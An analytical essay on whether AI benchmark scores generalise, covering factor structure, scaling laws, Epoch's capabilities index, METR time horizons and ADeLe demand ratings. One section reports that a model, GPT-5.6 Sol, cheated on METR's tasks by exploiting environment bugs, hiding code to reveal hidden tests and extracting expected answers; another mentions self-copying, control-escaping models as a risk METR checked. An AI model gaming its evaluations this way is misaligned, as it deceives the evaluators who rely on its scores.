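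Removing a straight-line trend over release date from the scores of all 19 models with five scores reduced the component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, but every correlation between benchmarks stayed positive. So release date doesn't explain the whole pattern in Krakauer's data, just as model size doesn't explain the whole pattern in Kearns's.

Krakauer then removes the first component and examines the remaining correlations. Seven of the ten are negative, and the average is −0.24, which he takes as a sign that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. But all five benchmarks load almost equally on the component, so removing it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model. A model that is above zero on one test therefore has to be below zero on another. For five tests, this arithmetic alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The average therefore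 doesn't reflect real trade-offs, though some of the individual pairs may.

Zhu's 79.4% is also the share of variance explained by a first principal component, and it comes from a much larger set of models tested in July 2026, well after reasoning models arrived. It covers different benchmarks and includes the trend over time, so the difference between it and Krakauer's 92% doesn't measure a decline. But it does make a general collapse of the pattern unlikely. In 2026, a model that did well on one of Zhu's twelve benchmarks still usually did well on the others.

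### Components that come back

A pattern is more useful for prediction if it appears again in a different set of models. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, checked this with results on individual items. They first calculate each benchmark's effective dimensionality. If the principal components carry shares s₁, s₂, … of the variance, it is

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

The result is 1 when one component accounts for all the variation and 4 when four components account for a quarter each. It is 1.7 for the six scores on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, so those scores contain much less independent information than six unrelated scores would.

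BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, seemed far more varied, with an effective dimensionality of 29 across 153 models, but only 8 components were stronger than those in randomly shuffled data. Sha and Zhao then split the models at random into two halves 50 times and compared the components. The first component was similar in both halves (average correlation 0.86), the second somewhat less so (0.69), and from the third onwards the correlations were below 0.5. A researcher who identified eight coding skills from the full data would probably recover only the first two from another sample of models, even of the same general type.

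A component that recurs can still be specific to a period. In SWE-bench Verified, the first component is almost identical to the overall success rate. The second almost perfectly separates 2025 agents from earlier ones (AUC 0.97), and Sha and Zhao suggest that it reflects a change in how agents navigate a project's code. An analysis of the earlier agents alone could not have found this difference.

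Even the direction of a correlation can depend on the sample. Across 4,576 models on the leaderboard, scores on a mathematics test (MATH) and a reasoning test (MuSR) had a correlation of about +0.5. In a selection of 188 models that over-represents well-known ones, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal partly to the mix of model sizes, but adjusting for size barely changed the correlation in the smaller group (−0.625), so something else about the selection or the models' training must be involved. Someone who had seen only the 188 models might expect a new model with better mathematics to reason worse, which is the opposite of what the full table suggests.

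Other relations are much steadier. Models ranked in nearly the same order on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, in all seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao examined, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. The subgroups included model families and size ranges. This is good evidence that the relation will hold for another open model of a familiar kind. For an unfamiliar kind of model, evaluators also need to know why scores on the two tests are correlated.

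### Measurement invariance

Psychologists who compare groups of people check for measurement invariance, which means that scores relate to the underlying trait in the same way in every group. Without it, equal scores can indicate different levels of the trait. For a single benchmark and factor, one can write the expected score as a + bf, where f is the level of skill, b is the loading and a is the expected score when f = 0. Scores are fully comparable only if a and b are the same in every group.

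Suppose that among earlier models the expected repair score, in percent, is 20 + 10f, where f is skill at tracing faults. A model needs f = 5 to reach the 70% threshold. Suppose also that a new group of models has memorized some of the fixes, which adds 10 points whatever their skill. Their expected score is 30 + 10f, so they reach 70% with f = 4. Each unit of skill still adds 10 points in both groups, and a factor analysis of either group would give the same loading. Yet the category "can repair software" now includes models that are worse at tracing faults than any it was meant to cover.

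The loading can change too. If a new kind of system uses an external debugger for most of the fault tracing, its expected score might be 60 + 3f. A two-unit difference in skill then moves the score by 6 points instead of 20. The benchmark is then a poor measure of the model's own skill, although it may still be a good measure of what the model and debugger can do together.

A factor describes differences between systems, so it can also appear or vanish when the set of systems changes. All 30 models that passed the repair benchmark can presumably read an English bug report. If they read equally well, reading doesn't contribute to the differences in their scores, and no factor for it will emerge, even though every repair requires it. If a group of systems trained only on code were added, reading English could become the largest factor. A factor that reflects how well models follow an output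 format will fade once every developer has solved that problem.

To test for invariance, researchers fit one statistical model in which a and b are the same in both groups and another in which they can differ, then check whether the second fits better by more than chance would explain. The test needs a good number of independent systems in each group, so it is hard to run when the new kind of system has only four members. Large samples can also contain fewer independent cases than their size suggests. Kearns's 4,395 models, for example, have only 64 distinct architectures.

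Krakauer uses a rough substitute, measuring how much the first component changes direction as each model is added to the sample. On the four-benchmark set, it never turned by more than 0.57 degrees. On the five-benchmark set, it turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added, which Krakauer calls a change in what general intelligence means for these models. But two directions 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.994, so the old and new components would weight the benchmarks almost identically. The result suggests stable loadings more than a break, though each step added only one model, and a stable direction doesn't show whether *a* has changed.

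Psychologists can often assume that the people they test next year will resemble those they tested this year. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in this sense, because developers may release only the models that do well on their own tests, and because models change quickly.

Once evaluators have a new model's scores on some of the tests, they can check whether it fits the old pattern. Zhu's three factors explained 88% of the variation in GDPval scores, but a few models scored far from what the factors predicted. Grok 4.3 without reasoning beat its prediction by more than one standard deviation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick were among those that did worse than predicted. For an untested model, evaluators would have to argue from its design that the earlier loadings and starting levels still apply.

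## How well do past scores predict systems not yet built?

Before training begins, a developer knows how much computation the next model will get and roughly what text it will learn from, but has no scores for it. Some forecasters use the amount of computation to estimate how well the model will predict text, then use that estimate to forecast its benchmark score. Others ignore the model's design and extrapolate from the trend in the best published scores. The first method can support a claim about a particular model, but the second usually can't, even when its forecasts are correct.

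### From computation to loss

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Its loss is low when it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Researchers have found that loss falls along a smooth curve as computation increases, and they call such a curve a scaling law. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form, which one can write as

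L(C) = k / C^γ + h

C is the training computation, roughly six operations per weight per token of text. The constant h is the part of the loss that more computation can't remove. Researchers estimate all three constants from models they have trained. If γ is 0.05, ten times as much computation reduces the removable part of the loss by about 11%, and half as much raises it by about 3.5%.

A scaling law of this kind is good evidence for counterfactual claims about loss. The researchers set each model's size and computation and keep the method and the text the same, so they see how a change in computation affects loss. M's developer could therefore say with some confidence what M's loss would have been with half the computation. But the claim about M was that it would have repaired fewer than 140 of the 200 bugs. To support that, the developer would also have to predict M's score from its loss.

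### From loss to a benchmark score

In the best case, a simple curve also describes the second step. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, write it as y = a·e^(cx) + b, where y is the score and x measures how badly the model predicts a chosen sample of text. A forecaster estimates a, b and c from small models, then uses the curve to predict a large model's score.

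An early dispute concerned tasks on which such prediction seemed impossible. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that small models did no better than chance on some tasks while much larger ones did well. They called these abilities emergent, because no one could have predicted the larger models' success from the small models' scores. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule can create the jump. Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, their success rates multiply, as in Wang and colleagues' chains of operations. A model that gets 50% of tokens right will then get about 0.1% of whole answers right, and one that gets 95% of tokens right will get about 60%. Steady improvement on tokens therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. Partial credit removes some of these jumps, though Lourie and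 colleagues cite later work in which others remained.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for another reason, which Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024. A model is marked correct only if it gives the right option more probability than each wrong one. Suppose it answers a question correctly, giving the right option 20% and the most likely wrong option 15%, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. After more training, it gives them 30% and 35%, so it gets the question wrong even though it now gives the right option more probability. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too.

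Lourie and colleagues checked how often the simple curve holds by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved at predicting text, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or had no trend.

That 39% depends partly on how the tasks were tested. Ten of them also appeared in a second study, where three behaved differently. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which offered more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might make more tasks predictable. For now, a forecaster has to show that the curve holds for a particular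 task and setup before relying on it.

The choice of text for measuring loss can also reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues used a reading comprehension test to compare models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to reach a given score sooner, but when they measured it on computer code, the C4 models did. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding that helps explain this. Pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in size, architecture and training settings, as long as the training text stays the same. A version of M trained on the same text with half the computation meets that condition, but the developer's next model probably won't, because developers keep changing their data.

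Other researchers have tried to avoid the middle step. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to the pretraining budget and reports predictable improvement on several popular benchmarks. This is compatible with the 39%, since a direct law can work for some benchmarks without working for most. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict accuracy instead of fitting a simple curve. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves, and it worked on model families it hadn't seen. But the network needs the model's accuracy so far as an input, so it can't make predictions for a model whose training hasn't started.

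Developers also train models further after pretraining, and much of M's skill at using an editor and a command line probably comes from that stage. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that models with similar training computation differ widely on tasks such as reasoning and following instructions. It therefore estimates the score a developer can attain, with high probability, from a given pretraining budget. This estimate is useful for planning, but a developer whose later training goes badly will score below it.

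### Predicting one score from others

Training many models just to fit a curve is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues used about 100 public models instead. Different families turn computation into skill at different rates, and a single curve from computation to score would fit them poorly. They put a small set of capabilities between the two:

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β·S + α

S ≈ θ log C + ν

E is the model's error rate on the task of interest, and σ⁻¹ converts it to log-odds. S is the model's position on three principal components of ordinary benchmark scores, C is computation, as before, and θ and ν differ between model families. The three components accounted for about 97% of the variance in those scores across 77 models. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation.

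They then fitted the first equation on 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. On four tasks from the emergence debate, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, the predictions were much better than those based on computation alone. Earlier studies, with about five models each, had too few points to show that the apparent jump was a steep but smooth curve. In May 2024 they published their fitted equations and committed to testing them on later models. By September they had tested 20 new models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and reported that the predictions still held. This test is stronger evidence than the first because no one could have adjusted the equations to fit models that hadn't come out.

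Ruan and colleagues also used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's results on two agent benchmarks. They held out only the top 10% of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other, so this finding is based on very few cases.

All these tests calculated S from the stronger model's existing scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the method predicts how an existing model will do on a test it hasn't taken. For a model that doesn't exist, a forecaster has to calculate S from the second equation, which requires values of θ and ν that a new family doesn't have. Kearns also argues that the components mostly track model size, so they may measure less than their names suggest.

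### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its model of a score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the table of results. Models that took both old and new tests link the two, so it can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have no test in common.

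If M has a capability of 150 and the repair benchmark has a difficulty of 140, with a = 0.1, M's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. A model at 158 should score about 86%, and one at 165 about 92%. The formula gives an expected score for an untested model on every benchmark in the index, if someone can predict the model's capability and one number is enough to describe that capability.

The usual way to predict capability is to extend the trend in the best score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Extending that earlier rate from GPT-4's score of 125.8 in March 2023 would have predicted a best score of about 153 in September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra reached 167 that month. On a benchmark with a difficulty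 of 160 and the same slope as before, a model at 153 would score 33% and a model at 167 would score 67%.

The same method worked well from August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 that month, and adding 15 points a year gives about 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual result. Epoch AI's data up to September 2026 also show a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. But a forecaster could not have known from the line alone that extending it would be badly wrong from early 2024 and almost exactly right from 2025. A real forecast would also have been harder than this back-test, because Epoch AI built the index and estimated the difficulties later.

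Whether progress has sped up again depends on which models are included. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That figure includes unreleased Anthropic models. In a commentary on the study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi accepts that, from public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once and the growth rate otherwise didn't change.

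How far the speed-up should be extrapolated depends on its cause. METR attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research and ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with the best public models, and cites economists who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the change. Catching up ends once a developer matches the best models, and spending can grow only as long as funding allows, but AI that speeds up AI research could keep the rate rising.

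### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates a model's time horizon. It pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to models. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, METR fits the curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

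where t is the task's length in human time and p is the model's chance of success. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The curve has the same form as Epoch AI's, with log h as capability and log t as difficulty, but here the difficulty comes from people's working times and not from the models' results. As METR (2026) shows, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but only about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6.

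The curve describes an average over tasks of the same length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm would therefore learn little from the 50% figure about whether GPT-5 could do a particular two-hour job.

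METR originally found that the best model's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and refitted the trend (METR, 2026). The doubling time depended on which models the fit included. The last column of the table extends each trend for a year from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes.

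| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

The choice of tasks also affected the trend. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the older tasks and 89 days with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

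To choose a row of the table, a forecaster has to judge what has caused the growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of computing budgets, because developers can't keep increasing that share. If so, the fastest recent rate would overstate growth in the following years.

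METR's tasks can't check any of the three forecasts in the table. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR has also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Tasks were also scarce in the range that the best models of 2025 were passing through. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in that range, between one and four hours.

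With so few long tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. As a test, METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The estimate fell to 9 hours, despite the better record, because failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's to about 7 hours.

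METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5 by two and a half months gives about 7 hours with the slowest doubling time and about 10 with the fastest. Both fall within the interval, so the new result can't be used to choose between them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors had already warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. The problem persisted after Opus 4.6. The full title of a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

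### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task didn't allow. It once hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and another time it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

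| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts measures something different. Someone who needs finished work should count them as failures, because an answer obtained by cheating is no use to them. Harding and Sharadin's account of abilities excludes outputs that aren't directed at the task, so it supports discarding the attempts, but doing so left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as successes measures how well Sol can satisfy a scorer by any means, which is a real ability but a different one from software engineering.

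METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The other scores are evidence about Sol, but the trend is much weaker evidence because a judgement based on it would have missed a sharp break from the past.

### How forecasts turned out

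On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She extended the long-run trend and adjusted upward for the possibility of a faster one. Within weeks, METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

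Starting from 12 hours in early February, even the slow doubling time of 196 days gives about 38 hours by the end of December, close to the top of Cotra's range. The projection falls to about 17 hours if it starts from the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval. By May, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which rules out the lowest part of Cotra's range, but METR's tasks couldn't reliably distinguish 24 hours from 40. Cotra's forecast was probably too low, but such forecasts are hard to score when models exceed what the test can measure.

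Larger groups have erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If experts all extend an old rate of progress through a period of acceleration, their forecasts will all be too low, so their agreement is little evidence that the forecasts are right.

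Naam makes the opposite complaint, that forecasts have been much too high, but he is talking about different work. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on Epoch AI's index, and people have used this rule to estimate horizons for models that METR never tested. At 15 points a year, the rule gives a doubling every four months, which fits the recent trend. But Naam calculates that the resulting horizons are 33 times longer than the tasks that models complete at the same success rate inside OpenAI.

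Part of that gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's times are for people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that someone who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does report rapid improvement, with estimated success on internal research tasks of two to four hours rising from 23% in March to 46% in October. A forecaster could underestimate progress on METR's tasks and overestimate it on OpenAI's in the same year.

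### The best system and a particular system

Cotra's forecast, the trend in Epoch AI's index and METR's doubling times all concern the best system at a given date. Because that can be any developer's system, a forecast about the best system can be reliable even when a forecast about a particular system isn't. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 30% chance of releasing a model next year that repairs 190 of the 200 bugs. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%, but the chance that M's developer does is still 30%. Real developers' results aren't independent, because they copy one another and buy the same chips, but the two forecasts still differ.

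To predict the score of M's successor from the trend, a forecaster has to know how far M is behind the best model and whether that gap will stay the same. Past gaps help if the developer has a long record, but less so if it has just changed its data, methods or budget, which are the changes people usually want a forecast about.

After testing GPT-5, METR made a narrower claim, that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models that copy themselves and escape control. It later tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, measured a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes (interval 75 to 350 minutes) and called the result on-trend. It also checked for risk-critical changes to what the model could access, its architecture or its training incentives, and found none. This check gives a better basis for a claim about a particular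 system, because it identifies changes that would have put the successor outside the claim. METR still tested the successor before relying on the earlier claim. In September 2026 it also tested Claude Opus 5.5 directly, using five difficult tasks and ten business days of access to help judge how much the model might speed up Anthropic's research (METR, 2026).

The trend in the best system's score can't predict how M would have scored with half the training computation, because it relates scores to dates and M's date would have been the same. The developer could instead train several smaller models on M's text, give them M's later training, and run each on the 200 bugs. If repairs rose smoothly with computation, the developer could estimate the score by interpolating between the smaller models and M, without extending the curve beyond the data. The estimate might still not show whether the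 score would be above the threshold, since M is only six repairs above it and the standard error on 200 bugs is also about six.

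## How well do past scores predict performance on new tasks?

Once a developer has released M, anyone with access can test it, but its users will still give it tasks that no benchmark contains. They can't tell from M's 73% on the repair benchmark which bugs it will repair. Some researchers therefore describe each benchmark item by what it requires and use past results to learn how those requirements affect a system's success. They can then describe a new task the same way and predict whether the system will succeed.

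### Demand scales

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is a detailed version of this method. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate every item on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover kinds of knowledge such as natural science. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet, and volume, which rises with the time a competent person would need. Volume has its own scale because a long item can be difficult even when no single step is, such as a set of ten simple additions that must all be right. A separate number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

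The levels run from 0 to 5 and above, and a written rubric gives three examples for each. They are defined by how people would perform, not the models under test. In a group of about 1,000 people, for instance, at least one would very probably answer a level 3 item correctly. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with that consensus, where 1 is perfect, so it applied the rubrics much as people did. That doesn't establish that a scale measures the ability it names. The sexism questionnaires that Jung and colleagues gave to models, for example, didn't measure sexism.

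For each model and scale, Zhou and colleagues then plot the success rate against the demand level. An item may be difficult for several reasons, so at each level they use only items that have no higher demand on any other scale. They fit a falling curve to the results and define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and solved 62% of the items used for that curve. Adding enough copies of the level 5 items would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3.

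Adding other models to the study can change a statistical factor but not an ability. The choice of items can still matter. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement to the version *Nature* published in 2026 that how they choose items for each curve depends on how the demands are correlated in the collection.

### From ratings to a prediction

In the supplement, a medical question about a 58-year-old man has a rating of 5 for applied science, which includes medicine, and 4 for natural science. It has a 3 for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality, and 2 or below on the other 13 scales. The question counts towards a model's curve for applied science but not natural science, because the applied science rating is higher.

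Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on every scale. One simple way to predict its success starts by turning each ability aᵢ and demand dᵢ into a probability:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aᵢ − dᵢ)))

This gives 27% for applied science, 50% for natural science, 73% for each demand at level 3, and at least 88% for each of the others. One formula that Zhou and colleagues tried combines such probabilities with a geometric mean. Without its term for guessing, the formula multiplies the 18 probabilities and takes the eighteenth root, which gives 81%. That seems much too high, because the model probably lacks the medical knowledge the question requires. Raising the model's applied science ability from 4 to 6 would increase the prediction only to 85%, because the many easy demands outweigh the difficult one. Multiplying the probabilities without taking the root would give 2%. Both calculations use the same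 ratings and abilities, so a prediction also needs a good rule for combining them.

Zhou and colleagues' main predictor is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that learns the rule from data. Each tree places the medical question in a group of earlier items, such as those rated at least 5 for applied science and at least 4 for natural science, and gives the share of them that the model solved. The forest averages these shares, so its prediction reflects how the model did on items with similar ratings.

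Zhou and colleagues also suggest using their method for counterfactuals, such as what would happen if a system had a higher ability. The random forest can't be used for this directly, because its inputs describe the item, not the model's abilities. The formula can, but it would predict that two more levels of medical knowledge add only four points on a difficult medical question. Evaluators would have to check such a prediction against actual models that differ in medical knowledge before relying on it.

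### Familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks

A predictor of single items should discriminate well, which means giving higher probabilities to the items the model will solve than to those it won't. Zhou and colleagues measure discrimination by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The predictor should also be well calibrated, meaning that the model solves about 70% of the items given a 70% chance. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

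If M repairs 73% of a firm's bugs, a predictor that gives every bug a 73% chance of being fixed is perfectly calibrated, and the firm can use it to estimate how many bugs M will repair. But the predictor has an AUC of 0.5, so it can't help the firm decide which bugs to give to M and which to an engineer.

Zhou and colleagues compared their predictor with two others that use the text of each question. One is a random forest that takes embeddings of the text (numbers representing its words), and the other is a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. The team tested all three on new items from familiar tasks, on whole tasks excluded from the training data, and on whole excluded benchmarks. The table gives averages over 15 models, with more weight for models that solved more items.

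| Measure | Predictor | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| AUC | Embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| AUC | Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Calibration error | Demand ratings | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Calibration error | Embeddings | 3.2 points | 4.7 points | 11.4 points |
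| Calibration error | Fine-tuned Llama | 4.3 points | 7.5 points | 12.1 points |

On familiar tasks, the ratings discriminate no better than the fine-tuned model, but they are better calibrated and take much less compute once the items have been rated. They are most useful on new benchmarks, where the embeddings do worse than chance. The ratings discriminate much less well there than on familiar tasks, but their calibration error remains small. However, that error is an average of 3.7 points, and larger errors on single benchmarks could cancel out if the predictions are too high for one and too low for another.

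The results also differ between models. For GPT-4o, the AUC of the demand ratings fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on held-out benchmarks. For o1, an early reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, barely above the fine-tuned model's 0.70. The ratings were still clearly better calibrated for o1, with an error of 1.5 points compared with the fine-tuned model's 9.5. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the drop in AUC to a lack of very difficult items, since the best models still solved many items at level 5. Today's models are stronger than o1, so the collection probably needs harder items before it can predict their failures. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the top level into finer levels.

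The ratings for skills and knowledge provide most of the information that helps predict success on new benchmarks. A predictor that uses only these 16 ratings has an AUC of 0.83 on familiar tasks and 0.73 on held-out benchmarks. A predictor that uses only the other three features, atypicality, volume and unguessability, still reaches 0.74 and 0.64. Those three mostly describe how people built the test, so a fair amount of a model's success is predictable without any information about the skills required.

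With six of the 19 inputs, including logical reasoning, unguessability and a rating for knowing the limits of one's knowledge, the AUC on held-out benchmarks is 0.742, almost the same as with all 19. So good predictions don't show that the models have 16 separate abilities, or that a failure comes from one distinct missing ability.

Reports of the method's accuracy can be misleading. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, reports about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B and says the method works even on unfamiliar tasks. The closest figures in the preprint are AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87, on familiar tasks. AUC and accuracy are different measures. GPT-4o solved 71% of the items, so a predictor that always predicted success would have 71% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5.

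All these tests come from the method's own developers. *Scales++* (2025) has since adopted 16 of the scales, but to choose small subsets of benchmark items rather than to predict success on a new benchmark. In a stronger test, another group would write new items, record the predictions, and only then run the models.

### New tasks but not new systems

Zhou and colleagues fit a separate predictor for each model, using that model's own results. The method can therefore support claims about how a tested model will do on new tasks, but not about untested models. To predict how M's successor would do on a new task, its developer would first have to run it on the rated items. A smaller collection of 6,179 items gives nearly the same ability profiles, so the developer could run fewer items but would still have to test the successor.

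A single predictor trained on the results of all 15 models, with a label identifying each model, did about as well as the separate predictors. But a label for a new model wouldn't help, because the predictor would have no results to associate with it.

Ruan and colleagues' scaling laws have the opposite limitation, since they can predict a new model's score only on a benchmark that earlier models have been tested on. The two methods can't be combined directly to predict how a new model will do on a new benchmark, because Ruan and colleagues' method predicts a total score, while ADeLe's predictor requires a record of which items the model solved. Reynolds warns of this general problem, that two well-supported inferences don't automatically support the inference that joins them, because the conclusion of one may not be the starting point the other requires.

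The existing collection would be of limited use even for M, because it consists of text questions, and few of its items require a model to act over many steps. Before predicting M's success on a new bug, evaluators would need to rate many bugs and record how M performs on them using its editor and command line. They could start with the 200 bugs in the repair benchmark, but that would give them far fewer results than the 16,108 that Zhou and colleagues had for each model.

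### An earlier test with simulated animals

Before ADeLe, several of its developers had tried to predict success from the features of a task, using a 2019 competition in which AI agents attempted tasks based on animal experiments. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) studied the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, in which an agent had to reach a reward in an open space. They expected success to depend on the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of the agent, but not on its colour or whether it was on the left or the right.

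Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates, but Juohmaru was reliable when rewards were large and close, whereas Sparklemotion's successes followed no clear pattern of size and distance. Sparklemotion also did better when the reward was on the left. A user could rely on Juohmaru for large, nearby rewards, but would have no comparable set of tasks on which to trust Sparklemotion.

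Burnell and colleagues then fitted a predictor to most of the results and tested it on the rest. Using each agent's average success rate gave an error of 33.6%, while using the three relevant features and the agent's identity gave 20.6%. This comparison seems to exaggerate the benefit of the features. The 33.6% is about the error from guessing at random in proportion to each agent's average, so that an agent with a 90% success rate is sometimes predicted to fail, whereas the predictor with features appears to have always chosen the more likely outcome. Mean squared error, which scores the probabilities themselves, fell from 17.6% to 15.4%.

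The held-out results also came from the same competition and agents, so the test corresponds to the "familiar tasks" column for ADeLe. ADeLe extends the approach by replacing features that suit one kind of task, such as distance to a reward, with scales that can describe almost any text question. It also tests the predictions on benchmarks that weren't used to train the predictor.

### Changing a task but keeping the skill

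Zhou and colleagues point out that two similar wordings of a question will usually get the same demand ratings, so their predictor gives both the same forecast. A model may still answer only one correctly. Evaluators can look for such differences by altering a task in ways that shouldn't change the skill it requires.

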